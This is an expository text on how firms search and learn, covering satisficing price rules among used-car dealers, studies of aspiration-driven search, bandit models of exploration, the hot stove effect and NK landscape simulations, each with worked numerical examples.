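Used-car dealers lower the price they will accept on a schedule. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, studied 628 dealers through online data and interviews, and found that 97% of them set prices by a rule like Simon's. A dealer starts with a high price, holds it for a fixed time and then cuts it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. Dealers adapt the rule to their surroundings; for instance, they wait less before a cut where there are more people and competitors, because they can tell sooner that a car won't sell at its current price.

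The rule has an odd consequence that the researchers call the "cheap twin paradox". Suppose a dealer prices a car at $12,000 and cuts the price by $500 every four weeks. If an almost identical car arrives after eight weeks, the dealer prices it at $12,000, even though the first car is now on sale for $11,000. A maximiser would be unlikely to do this, because the first car's failure to sell at $12,000 suggests that the second may not sell at that price either.

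An economic model in which every dealer prices optimally, given what the others do, fits the average price and the spread of prices across the whole market. It doesn't predict the high starting prices, the long periods without a change or the cheap twins. This illustrates Simon's warning that facts about markets often can't distinguish between theories of decision-making. In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, a working paper on the same dealers, Artinger and Gigerenzer also report first evidence that the rule can earn more than the economic model's optimal strategy, given how uncertain the market is.

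Armstrong and Huck, in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, argue that another reason satisficing firms can sometimes earn more than maximisers is that they avoid price wars with their rivals. Suppose two shops buy the same radio for $40, sell it for $50 and share 100 customers a week equally, so each earns $500. If one shop cuts its price to $49, it wins all the customers and earns $900 a week until the other responds, and further cuts by both can bring the price down to almost $40. If both owners are satisfied with $450 a week, neither makes the first cut, and each shop keeps earning $500.

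### Do firms search when they do badly?

Researchers can't record each step of a company's search, so they estimate its aspiration level from its own and its rivals' past results and check whether companies below that level search or change more. Henrich Greve did some of the best-known work of this kind. In a 1998 study of American radio stations, he compared each station's audience with its own past audience and with those of other stations in its market. Stations became less likely to change their programming as they rose above these levels. In 2003 he found that Japanese shipbuilders launched fewer new products when their performance was above their aspirations.

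*Unfinished business* (2023) pools 516 estimates from 205 studies of how firms respond to their performance, for example by changing their strategy, risk-taking or research spending. Firms responded more the further they fell below their aspirations, but the correlation was only −0.076, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in how firms responded.

There was no clear overall effect above the aspiration level. The researchers separated the estimates that showed more change above aspirations from those that showed less, and found average correlations of 0.087 and −0.077. This is weak evidence for two kinds of response, because sorting the estimates by sign would produce one positive and one negative average even if the true effect were zero and the estimates varied only by chance.

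The weak overall correlation may partly reflect how researchers measure aspirations. Suppose a firm earns 8%, its historical aspiration is 7%, similar firms earn 10% and the industry's leaders earn 15%. If the firm starts to search, a researcher who uses the historical aspiration will count this as evidence against problemistic search, and one who uses either of the other two figures will count it as support. The managers may care about only one of these comparisons, and a researcher who uses another will then find a weaker relationship than really exists.

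Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, pooled 263 estimates from 156 studies. Average effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the type of aspiration, the measure of performance and whether the study looked at search or actual change. Search and change need separate measures because managers may search hard and find nothing worth adopting. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, which covers 99 studies, compares targets based on similar firms with targets based on top performers. The type of target affected the results, mostly for firms above their aspirations.

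### Firms in serious trouble

Firms with the biggest shortfalls may search less than firms with smaller ones. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that when an organisation is under threat, the people in charge take in less information, centralise control and fall back on what they know best.

Managers near bankruptcy may also concentrate on survival instead of their aspirations. Suppose a firm aims for a profit of $10 million and has to close if it makes less than $2 million. A risky project has equal chances of adding $4 million and losing $2 million. If the firm currently makes $8 million, the project gives it an even chance of beating its target, and failure would still leave it with $6 million. If it makes $3 million, even success would leave it short of the target, and failure would close it. In a 2006 study of shipbuilders, Pino Audia and Greve found a similar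 pattern. When performance was low, small firms became less likely to expand their factories, but large firms, which could better survive a failed investment, did not.

Other managers may not admit that they are in trouble. Managers of the firm that earns 8% can ignore its peers and point out that it is doing better than it did in the past. *Unfinished business* cites both explanations, attention to survival and flattering self-assessment, for why some firms respond little to poor performance. If firms search more as they fall somewhat short and less as they approach bankruptcy, a study that fits one straight line to all firms will find only a weak effect of performance on search.

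Even a strong response to shortfalls would not prove that managers satisfice. Sakhartov and Folta simulated firms that had no aspiration levels and always chose the strategy with the highest expected return, given what they knew. They then applied the methods of several well-known studies, including Greve's study of radio stations, to these firms and found that the tests were highly likely to classify the maximisers as satisficers.

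If a maximising firm earns 8% while its rivals earn 10% with another method, it will switch because it expects to do better with theirs. To a researcher, it looks like a firm that changed because it was below its social aspiration. Sakhartov and Folta recommend testing both explanations on the same data, measuring what firms expected from their alternatives as well as what they aspired to. The most informative firms would be those that are beating their targets when a better method becomes available, because a maximiser that knows of the method will adopt it, while a satisficer has no reason to look for it.

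## What does a firm learn from noisy results?

Simon's house seller knows what an offer is worth as soon as it arrives. Managers who fund a new product usually have to wait for results, and even then a good product can lose money in its first year while a poor one does well. Researchers study learning from such noisy results with the bandit model, in which someone chooses repeatedly among known options and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, but the gambler in the model faces a machine with several arms, which pay out at different, unknown rates.

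### Funding one division or another

Puranam and colleagues compare the gambler to a chief executive who knows which divisions want capital but not what each would earn with it. In the simplest version, head office funds one division a year, which either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0). Suppose division A would succeed in 75% of years and division B in 50%. After some mixed results, head office estimates A's chance of success at 50% and B's at 66%, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

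If head office always funds the division it rates highest, it will choose B. This is exploitation, which means using the option that currently looks best. Exploration means trying one of the others. Many modellers represent the balance between the two with the softmax rule, which turns beliefs into probabilities of choice:

probability of choosing B = e^(belief in B / τ) ÷ [e^(belief in A / τ) + e^(belief in B / τ)]

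Here e is about 2.718 and τ is the exploration parameter. If τ is 0.1, the exponents are 5 for A and 6.6 for B, and head office funds B with probability 0.83. If τ is 1, the exponents are 0.5 and 0.66, and the probability is 0.54, so the choice is nearly random. Puranam and colleagues suggest that τ could rise when performance falls below the aspiration level, which would add problemistic search to the model.

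Once the year's result is in, head office revises its belief about the division it funded:

new belief = old belief + φ × (result − old belief)

The learning rate φ lies between 0 and 1. If B fails, a head office with a learning rate of 0.9 cuts its belief from 0.66 to 0.066, so its new belief depends almost entirely on one bad year. With a learning rate of 0.1, the belief falls only to 0.594. The bakery's owner, who moved her estimate halfway towards each Saturday's profit, had a learning rate of 0.5.

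Managers could also rate each division by the plain average of its results. The learning rate then falls with experience. If the starting belief counts as one observation, the first result moves the belief halfway toward that result, the second moves it a third of the way, and the ninth a tenth.

### Giving up on the better division

Suppose head office can fund a safe division that always earns $5 million a year, or a risky one that earns $10 million or $1 million with equal chances. Head office starts with the correct belief that the risky division averages $5.5 million. It always funds the division it believes earns more, and its learning rate is 0.5, so each result moves its belief halfway toward that result. If the risky division earns $1 million in the first year, the belief drops to $3.25 million and head office switches to the safe division for good. It can't find out that the year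 was unlucky, because it gets no more results from the risky division. If the risky division earns $10 million in the first year, the belief rises to $7.75 million, but a bad second year still takes it below $5 million. After three years, only one in eight such companies would still fund the risky division, even though it earns more on average.

Good luck does less lasting damage than bad luck, because managers who overrate a division keep funding it and further results lower their estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that has burned itself and, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, would never jump even on a cold stove.

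None of the managers in the example dislikes risk. Every year they choose the division they think earns more on average. But an outsider who saw seven companies in eight leave the risky division for a safe one that earns less would probably conclude that their managers were giving up earnings to avoid risk. Denrell and March argue that learning can in this way make people and organisations look risk-averse, or resistant to anything new, even when they are not.

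The same rule can also make managers look reckless. If a division earns $6 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses $14 million in the other, it averages $5 million, the same as the safe division. But 77% of the companies that try it for five years will see only good results and prefer it.

Slower learning makes head office less likely to drop the better division after bad years, but also slower to correct an estimate that is too high. The table shows the share of companies that would still choose the risky division after three years. In the last column, the risky division's good years bring $8 million instead of $10 million, so it averages only $4.5 million, although head office again starts out expecting $5.5 million.

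| Learning rate | Risky division is better ($5.5 million) | Risky division is worse ($4.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.1 | 6 in 8 | 4 in 8 |

The fast learners drop the better division as often as the worse one, because they react to the first bad year whatever the division's average. The slow learners keep the better division more often, but half of them also keep the worse one. Denrell and March similarly describe how people who adapt more slowly or less precisely are more likely to take up risky and new activities, but also more likely to stay with poor ones.

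Head office rarely cuts off a division completely, and a company that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that beliefs are still biased when a bad impression leads only to a smaller sample. In his example, an option's results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two results, then ten more if their average is above 0 but only one more if it is below. Ten more results bring a first average of 1 down to about 0.17, on average, but one more result brings a first average of −1 up only to about −0.67. The final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below 0, even though the learner simply averages all the results.

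A Bayesian learner, who gives a small sample the right weight, is not too pessimistic on average. But Denrell also proved that if both the results and the learner's initial uncertainty follow normal distributions, more than half of such learners end up with a lower opinion than they started with. The minority who end up with a higher opinion make larger revisions, which offset the others' on average. He reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals, and cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin that used field data to explain executives' risk-taking by the same effect.

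### How much exploration pays?

Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that the bandit problem has an optimal strategy. It rates each option by its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, because an option that has rarely been tried may be better than it looks. But except in special cases, calculating the bonus takes more information and computation than any manager has, so modellers compare simpler rules.

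*Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) simulated 25,000 organisations that each chose among ten options for 500 periods. The options' chances of success averaged 50% but varied widely, and the organisations rated each option by its average result. *Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014) repeated the simulation and published fuller results. Posen and Levinthal divided τ by ten, so the table converts the figures to the softmax formula given above.

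| Exploration parameter | Successes | Periods with a change of option | Accuracy of beliefs (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 74% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 0.025 | 76% | 2% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 78% | 18% | 0.59 |
| 0.075 | 77% | 39% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 54% | 0.72 |

Moderate exploration does best, as James March had argued in 1991 with a different model. Organisations that hardly explore settle on the first option that does reasonably well. Those that explore most know most about their options but make little use of what they know, because they keep going back to options they have good reason to think are worse. Still, the best amount of exploration beats the worst by only four percentage points. Choosing at random would succeed half the time, so most of the gain over chance comes from learning at all.

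Even this modest advantage depends on how the organisations learn. *Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025) gave simulated organisations a fixed learning rate instead of a plain average of past results. With ten options and 100 periods, those with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration did best, earning 11% less than if they had chosen the best option every time. Organisations that used plain averages fell about 12% short of that benchmark, even with their best amount of exploration. A plain average hardly changes after many results, so these organisations need exploration to move them off an option they have long favoured. With a fixed learning rate, a run of failures is enough to make an organisation try something else.

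Organisations that learned fast did badly. With ten options, they performed worst at a learning rate of 1, where they judged an option only by its latest result.

Levinthal and Schliesmann also gave the organisations 100 options, too many to try properly in 100 periods. Slow learners that never explored tried only seven or eight of them, and the best one they found was typically better than about 90% of the list. Slow learners with an exploration parameter of 0.1 tried about 60 and found options close to the top. But when they were using one of the ten best options, they stayed with it in the next period only about 5% of the time, so they gained little from finding one. They lost 44%, compared with 21% for those that never explored.

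When the researchers removed the noise, one trial revealed an option's true value, and moderate exploration was best again. An organisation that never explored then stopped at the first option that beat its initial expectation, as a satisficer would. The case for deliberate exploration is therefore strongest where managers can easily tell a good option from a bad one, as in testing materials for a light bulb filament, and weaker where they have to judge a project by a few years of ambiguous results.

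### When conditions keep changing

Posen and Levinthal added shocks to their simulation to test how much firms should explore when their markets change. Each period had some chance of a shock, which gave each option an even chance of getting a new success rate. As shocks became more frequent, the best amount of exploration first rose, then fell once they came more often than about once in a hundred periods. The fall goes against the intuition that firms should explore more in changing markets because what they know goes out of date.

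Change makes a firm's existing knowledge less valuable, which is a reason to explore, but it also shortens the useful life of anything the firm discovers. Suppose a manufacturer can spend $1.2 million testing a new process, with an even chance of finding a way to save $1 million a year. If the saving would last ten years, the test is worth $5 million on average. If the market changes so often that the saving would last only two years, the test is worth $1 million on average, which is less than it costs.

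A changing market also makes firms explore more without deciding to. When a firm's favourite option does worse than expected, its ratings of the options move closer together, and the softmax rule then picks lower-rated options more often. With τ at 0.1 and two options rated 0.8 and 0.5, a firm picks the lower-rated one 5% of the time. If the favourite's rating slips to 0.7, this rises to 12%. Posen and Levinthal call this extra exploration an action bias. They found that firms explored too little when shocks improved the options overall, because the firms credited the improvement to whatever they were already doing.

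Posen and Levinthal's example from industry is the American car market after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply. General Motors moved money into the electric Volt, while Ford put more of its effort into refining its existing engines and models. By the time the Volt went on sale in 2010, oil was cheaper and buyers were short of money. The case illustrates the argument but hardly tests it, since which company seems to have chosen better depends on the year in which they are compared. Posen and Levinthal acknowledged that later fuel prices might make the Volt worthwhile.

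LiCalzi and Marchiori objected that the simulated firms were averaging in results from before the shocks, which were no longer informative. In their version, a firm compares the older and newer halves of its results from an option, and the more they differ, the more likely it is to discard the older half. When it does, it also discards its opinion of any option it hasn't tried since it last discarded results. These firms needed less exploration. When LiCalzi and Marchiori ran the simulations for 5,000 periods, the best amount of exploration fell as shocks became more frequent, and the initial rise came entirely from including a world with no shocks. Few real firms operate in such a world, so the rise has little practical importance.

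In Levinthal and Schliesmann's simulations, the best firms hardly explored at any level of turbulence. They did better by learning slightly faster as shocks became more common, but even when a shock came in about a third of all periods, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced their losses only from 31% to 30%. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) likewise reports that frequent changes of direction undermine the value of exploration. The models differ on how much firms should explore, but none supports the rule that firms should explore more whenever their environment changes more.

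### Is a firm one learner?

All these simulations give the organisation a single set of beliefs and a single learning rate. This is reasonable when one powerful person makes the decisions. Puranam and colleagues suggest that in other firms, success may strengthen the coalition that backed a choice, or turn the choice into a routine, so that the firm as a whole repeats what has worked.

They cite experience curves as indirect evidence that organisations learn by reinforcement. These curves show performance improving as a firm gains experience, quickly at first and then more slowly, which they regard as a hallmark of this kind of learning.

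Other processes produce the same curve, however. Suppose a factory tries a new method every month, measures its value exactly and keeps the best so far. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best one averages 0.50 after one month, 0.67 after two, 0.75 after three and 0.80 after four. The gains shrink as they do on an experience curve, even though the factory's measurements contain no noise. Workers who get faster at a single task could also produce a similar curve without choosing between methods.

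Reinforcement does not always produce an experience curve. The companies with the risky division and a learning rate of 0.5 earn $5.5 million on average in their first year. By the fourth year, when seven in eight have moved to the safe division, they average about $5.06 million, even though they have learned from every result. The presence or absence of an experience curve is therefore weak evidence of whether a firm follows the bandit model's rules.

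A single belief can also misrepresent a group. Suppose three directors rate division B at 0.5, but one rates division A at 0.9 and the other two rate it at 0.45. A has the higher average rating, at 0.6, but the directors vote two to one for B. If A's supporter retires, the average changes without any new results. Unlike slot machines, divisions may also perform worse because their budgets are smaller, and their managers can learn how to impress head office.

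Yearly records of what each division received and earned would provide a better test. Researchers could check whether head office cut a division's funding after a loss that was plainly bad luck, such as a flood at a plant, and how long it took to restore the money. They could also check whether one bad year changes the budget less for a division with a long record than for a new one, as it should if head office judges divisions by their average results. If the budget changes equally for both, a fixed learning rate describes the firm better, and in the simulations a firm with a fixed rate has much less reason to explore.

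## How does a firm search when its choices depend on one another?

In the bandit model, head office has a short list of options and judges each by its own results. A firm that redesigns its business has to combine many choices, and the value of one often depends on the others. A wide range of designs may help a furniture maker that sells online, where it can show them all, but hurt one that sells through shops with little floor space. The NK model represents this kind of problem as a search over N choices, where the value of each depends on K of the others. Daniel Levinthal brought it from evolutionary biology into organisation research in 1997, and researchers still use it as a standard representation of interdependent choices, as in *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026).

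### Climbing one choice at a time

The modeller first builds a task environment with N yes-or-no choices, each written as 1 or 0. Three choices, for example, make eight configurations, from 000 to 111. Each choice's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices. The computer draws these contributions at random between 0 and 1, and a configuration's performance is the average of its N contributions.

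With N = 3 and K = 2, every contribution depends on all three choices. If the contributions at 000 are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.30, performance there is their average, 0.45. Changing any one choice replaces all three contributions with new draws, whereas with K = 0 it would replace only one.

The simulated firm starts at a configuration of choices, usually a random one. In each period it considers changing one choice, and it makes the change if performance would rise. Modellers call this local search because the firm considers only alternatives that differ slightly from its current practice. They also call it hill climbing because they picture the configurations as a landscape in which higher ground means better performance.

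Suppose the furniture maker's three choices are whether to make furniture to order, whether to sell online and whether to offer a wide range.

| Configuration | Made to order | Online | Wide range | Performance | Best single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 0.45 | to 100 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 0.50 | to 011 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0.40 | to 011 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 0.60 | to 111 |
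| 100 | yes | no | no | 0.55 | none |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 0.35 | to 111 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 0.48 | to 111 |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 0.70 | none |

A firm at 000 that adopts the best single change starts making furniture to order, which raises its performance to 0.55. It then stops at 100, because any further single change would lower its performance, although doing all three things would raise it to 0.70. Configuration 100 is a local peak, which means it performs better than every configuration that differs from it in one choice.

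If the firm tries a wide range first, it gains only 0.05. But selling online then takes it to 0.60, and making to order takes it to 0.70. A firm that tries changes in random order and keeps the first one that helps is equally likely to end at either peak.

The firm gets stuck because the value of a wide range depends on the other two choices. A wide range raises the firm's value by 0.05 for a firm at 000 and by 0.20 for one that sells online, but lowers it by 0.20 for one that makes furniture to order and sells it through shops.

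### How many peaks?

When K = 0, there is only one peak. The best setting for each choice doesn't depend on the other choices, so the firm can improve its choices one by one until it reaches the best configuration.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1 and every contribution depends on every choice, so each configuration's performance is an independent random draw. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out how many peaks to expect. A configuration is a peak if it outperforms all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 configurations is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a given configuration is a peak is 1/(N + 1). With 2^N configurations, the average number of peaks is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), which is 2 for three choices, about 93 for ten and almost 50,000 for twenty.

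The landscape has so many peaks that a climb ends quickly. Kauffman and Levin estimated that a climber who always makes the best single change stops after fewer than two steps on average, even when starting from the worst configuration.

But interdependence also creates better configurations. In *An Algorithm to Effect Prompt Termination of Myopic Local Search*, Chanda (2021) ran the standard climbing rule on 10,000 random landscapes with 16 choices each.

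| K | Average performance reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.64 |

With K = 0, each choice has only two possible contributions, and the better of two random draws averages 0.67, so the climbers could hardly have done better. With K = 2, each choice has eight possible contributions, and some configurations combine several high ones, so climbers do better than with K = 0 even though some get stuck. With K = 15, the best configuration on a landscape typically performs at about 0.8, but climbers stop far below it.

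### Same rule, different firms

Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, showed how lasting differences can arise among firms that all search by the same rule, whereas economists usually expect competing firms with the same opportunities to end up doing much the same thing. If there are several peaks, the one a firm finds depends on where it started, so its form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form. If two furniture makers always take the best single change, the one that starts at 000 will end at 0.55 and the one that starts at 010 will end at 0.70. Neither firm then has any reason to change. The second is no better managed than the first, though a researcher who compared them might credit its success to its managers.

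Levinthal combined this search with competition that removes poorly performing firms. He found that tightly coupled firms, whose choices depend strongly on one another, often fail when the environment changes. For example, if delivery costs rise for the furniture makers and every configuration that includes online sales loses 0.25, the firm at 111 drops from 0.70 to 0.45. To reach 100, which still yields 0.55, it would have to both stop selling online and narrow its range. If it makes only one of these changes, its performance falls to 0.35 or 0.23. A climber therefore stays at 111, and the firm that used to do best now does worse than its rival at 100.

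If the choices were independent, the firm could respond to higher delivery costs by reconsidering only its online sales. Consistent with this, Levinthal found that successful "reorientations" were strongly associated with survival among tightly coupled firms but not among loosely coupled ones, which could adapt by local search.

Levinthal and Posen (2007) argue in *Myopia of Selection* that competition can also remove firms that would have performed better later. Before delivery costs rise, a furniture maker that starts at 010 performs at 0.40, below the 0.45 of one that starts at 000. If the weaker firm fails in the first year, the market loses the one that would have reached 0.70.

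In these examples, only outside events change the landscape. Arthur and Sibani (2016), in *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes*, object that the NK model puts all firms on the same landscape and ignores how each firm's moves change it. If ten rivals copy the firm at 111, they may push down online prices until 111 is no longer a peak. A fixed landscape therefore suits a firm's internal arrangements, such as how it organises a factory, better than its choice of market.

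### Changing several choices at once

A firm can leave a local peak by changing more than one choice at a time, which modellers call a long jump. In Kauffman's version, the firm picks a whole new configuration at random and adopts it if it performs better. From 100, two of the seven other configurations are better, so the furniture maker has a two-in-seven chance of escaping with its first jump.

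But long jumps soon become less productive. If a firm has already tried 99 random configurations and kept the best, the next one has a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all. Local search has an advantage over random jumps when K is low, because neighbouring configurations then share most of their contributions, so a good configuration tends to have good neighbours.

A firm might instead consider every change of one or two choices. With ten fully interdependent choices, Kauffman and Levin's formula gives about 18 configurations that no such change can improve, compared with 93 peaks for single changes. But the firm then has to evaluate 55 alternatives at each step instead of ten.

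No firm could try every combination of its choices. *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2007) examined published maps of how firms' activities depend on one another. The maps contained between 18 and 48 activities. If each of 48 activities were a yes-or-no choice, there would be about 280 trillion combinations, and testing one every second would take about nine million years.

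Finding the best configuration in an NK model is also NP-hard, as Jan Rivkin pointed out in 2000. Nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of N, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The number of configurations doesn't depend on K, so NP-hardness is more than the impossibility of trying them all, which is how Puranam and colleagues explain it. If a firm's 48 choices are independent, it can find the best configuration with 48 comparisons, one for each choice. Once the choices interact, no known shortcut works in general, though particular landscapes may still be easy.

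### Which choices affect which?

Most NK models set at random which choices interact. Kauffman had a good reason to do this for genes, since biologists didn't know how the genes interacted. But managers and engineers often know which of their decisions affect which others.

Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated firms with twelve choices to test how much the pattern of interactions among choices matters. They kept the number of interactions the same as in a random model with K = 2 but arranged them in different patterns. The average number of peaks ranged from 3.4 to 129 across these patterns.

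The fewest peaks appeared when a few central choices influenced the rest, and the rest influenced no other choices. Once a firm has settled the three central choices, it can settle each of the other nine separately, so there can be at most eight peaks, one for each setting of the central choices. Here, 56.4% of climbing firms reached the best configuration.

Only 3.3% did so in the opposite pattern, where a few choices depended on many others. Any change the firm makes then also changes how much those few choices contribute to performance, and the resulting loss can outweigh the benefit of the change. A single choice that depends on many others is enough to create this problem. When Rivkin and Siggelkow took twelve independent choices and made one of them depend on all the others, the number of peaks rose from 1 to 58.

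They also built landscapes from the interactions engineers had recorded in two real products, a car's brake system and a cartridge developed at Kodak.

| Product | Choices | Peaks with the real pattern | Peaks with a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake system | 13 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Cartridge | 14 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

The random patterns produced fewer peaks than the real ones, even though they had slightly more interactions. The differences are small compared with the range from 3.4 to 129, so assuming random patterns would not have caused serious errors about these two designs. It might for a firm with a few dominant choices, and Siggelkow had found that some choices at the investment company Vanguard were much more central than others. Rivkin and Siggelkow confirmed that more interactions produce more peaks as long as the pattern stays the same, so the standard result about K does not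 depend on random patterns.

### Does the firm know what a change is worth?

The standard climber knows exactly how well a neighbouring configuration would perform before adopting it, though it doesn't know the whole landscape. Puranam and colleagues suggest imagining that the firm gets this knowledge from an experiment it can reverse, or from a calculation that the modeller leaves out. This is plausible for a furniture maker testing a new glue, but much less so for one considering selling online, which could draw the wrong conclusion even from a year's results, as head office did in the bandit model.

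In 2007 Thorbjørn Knudsen and Levinthal simulated firms that misjudge their alternatives, and found that moderate errors can help. Suppose the furniture maker knows its current performance but overestimates or underestimates each alternative by 0.10, with equal probability. At 100, where it performs at 0.55, selling online as well would lower its performance to 0.48. Half the time, the firm expects 0.58 and makes the change. From there it can move to 111, where it stays because the best neighbour performs at 0.60 and never appears better than 0.70.

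If the errors are 0.15, that neighbour sometimes looks like 0.75, and the firm abandons the best configuration too. Knudsen and Levinthal likewise found that firms with large errors cannot hold on to good choices. Errors help only because the climber never knowingly accepts a loss. A firm that accepted a temporary one could escape from 100 without misjudging anything.

### Satisficing managers

Hill climbing is the most common search rule in agent-based models of this kind, according to Wall and Leitner's *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020). Unlike a satisficer, a hill climber adopts any improvement, however small, and never accepts a decline.

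*Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) compares the two rules. Its simulated firms have twelve choices divided among four managers, each of whom earns more when their own three choices contribute more. In every period, a satisficing manager examines alternatives one at a time, beginning with those that change a single choice, and takes the first they expect to meet their aspiration level, which is the improvement they demand. This level starts at zero and moves halfway towards the latest change in performance. If performance rises by 0.10 in the first period, the manager demands an improvement of 0.05 in the next. If performance then falls by 0.15, the aspiration level drops to −0.05, and the manager will accept an alternative that they expect to lower performance slightly.

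The managers also adjust the maximum number of alternatives they will examine. This limit starts at two and tends to rise when they find nothing satisfactory. Wall compared them with climbers who examine either two or six alternatives in every period and take the best if it seems to be an improvement. All the managers make small errors of judgement and assume that their colleagues' choices will stay the same.

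The table shows averages from 2,500 runs of 250 periods each. Final performance is given as a percentage of the best possible. In the interdependent case, each choice depends on three choices that belong to other managers.

| Search rule | Performance, independent managers | Performance, interdependent managers | Periods with a change, interdependent managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 99.3% | 85.5% | 59.8% |
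| Climbing, two alternatives | 95.1% | 89.0% | 10.9% |
| Climbing, six alternatives | 99.6% | 75.2% | 83.5% |

The satisficers beat the climbers who examined two alternatives when the managers were independent, because failure made the satisficers search further. But these climbers did better when the managers were interdependent. Each manager's changes disrupted the others' results, so the others made changes too, and the firm rarely settled down. From the lowest to the highest level of interdependence Wall tried, the satisficers' performance fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the climbers with two alternatives.

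This instability seems to depend more on how many alternatives managers examine than on changes in their aspiration levels. The climbers with six alternatives had fixed aspirations, yet they changed their choices more often and performed worse than the satisficers. Wall could have separated the two influences by giving satisficers a fixed limit of two alternatives. Her results also depend on dividing the firm's choices among managers who act at the same time, so they don't show that a single satisficing owner would do worse than a climber.

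Even so, the comparison shows that results from climbing models may not hold for other search rules. According to *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026), a key result of this literature is that performance depends on both the search rule and the landscape. This matches Simon's comparison of the decision maker's abilities and the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

### Stopping when results are good enough

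Wall's satisficing managers never stop searching. A manager who has found the best settings doesn't know it, so after failing to find an improvement, the manager examines more alternatives in later periods. The standard hill climber doesn't stop either. Chanda points out that it can't tell when it has reached a peak, so it keeps trying changes that all fail. Cyert and March's managers, in contrast, pause when results are satisfactory.

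Adding such a pause to the NK model can make a firm do worse or better. If the furniture maker at 000 aspires to 0.50 and tries a wide range first, it reaches its target and stops, although two more changes would take it to 0.70. But if a firm at 100 aspires to 0.60, its 0.55 falls short and no single change helps, so it has a reason to consider changing two choices at once. One of the three pairs of changes leads to 111.

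Puranam and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, in which a firm searches further away after failure and returns to local search after success. Firms that follow it improve more slowly at first than plain hill climbers, but tend to overtake them because they can leave poor peaks. As of 2015, modellers had not explored such problemistic search in NK models in great depth.

The firm may also stop searching before it finds a better combination, because its aspirations adapt. Suppose the furniture maker at 100 moves its aspiration level a quarter of the way towards its actual performance each year, and searches only while the shortfall is more than 0.02. It will search for four years. If it tries one random pair of changes a year, it has an 80% chance of finding 111 in that time. A firm with twelve choices has 66 pairs, and if only one of them helps, its chance of finding that pair in four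 years is about 6%.

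## Where do a firm's alternatives and beliefs come from?

The furniture maker in the NK model starts with a list of three choices but knows nothing about how they interact. It can't reason that a wide range will sell better online, so it can find out only by trying. Real managers aren't given such a list, but they usually have some opinion, right or wrong, about which choices work well together.

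According to Knudsen's *Two faces of search*, it is well established in models of learning that decision-makers have to construct their alternatives. This is true of configurations, which the furniture maker encounters one at a time, but not of the choices that make them up. Csaszar and Levinthal (2016), in *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, point out that in both landscape and bandit models, the decision-maker already understands the possible actions and how to measure performance.

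### A map with fewer choices

Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, gave simulated managers a simplified map of an NK landscape. The managers are aware of only some of the N choices. For each combination of those choices, the map shows the average performance of all configurations that share it. The managers pick the combination with the best average, set the other choices at random, and then improve by local search.

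Suppose the furniture maker's owner thinks only about whether to sell online. The four configurations with online sales average 0.55 and the four without average 0.46, so she sells online. She then reaches 0.70 by repeatedly making the best single change, whatever her other two choices were at the start. A firm that starts from a random one of the eight configurations and searches the same way reaches 0.70 from six of them and stops at 0.55 from the other two, so it averages 0.66.

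Her map is crude, and she may well start at 010, which performs at only 0.40. But the map keeps her away from the two configurations where a climb ends at the lower peak, which a different map might not do. If she considered only whether to make furniture to order, she would decide to do so, because the average performance is 0.52 with it and 0.49 without. She would then reach the higher peak of 0.70 three times in four, no more often than with a random start.

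How much a map helps depends on how strongly the choices interact. Suppose managers see three of ten choices. If the choices are independent, the map shows the right setting for all three, which raises expected performance at the start from 0.50 to 0.55. Local search would have found those settings anyway, so the advantage doesn't last. If every choice depends on every other, each of the map's eight averages covers 128 unrelated configurations, and the best average is only about 0.01 above the mean. A lasting gain therefore requires enough interaction to trap local search, but not so much that the averages are useless to managers.

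Gavetti and Levinthal concluded that even a crude mental map of its environment is a powerful guide to where a firm should begin its search. They also found that changing the map can help the firm adapt, although the firm may lose some of what it learned under the old one.

### Borrowing from another industry

Managers who enter an unfamiliar industry have no averages to consult, but they may know an industry that looks similar. Thomas Stemberg, a former supermarket executive, founded Staples after asking whether he could create a Toys "R" Us for office supplies. The founder of Toys "R" Us had copied the supermarket. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) uses these cases to introduce a model of reasoning by analogy.

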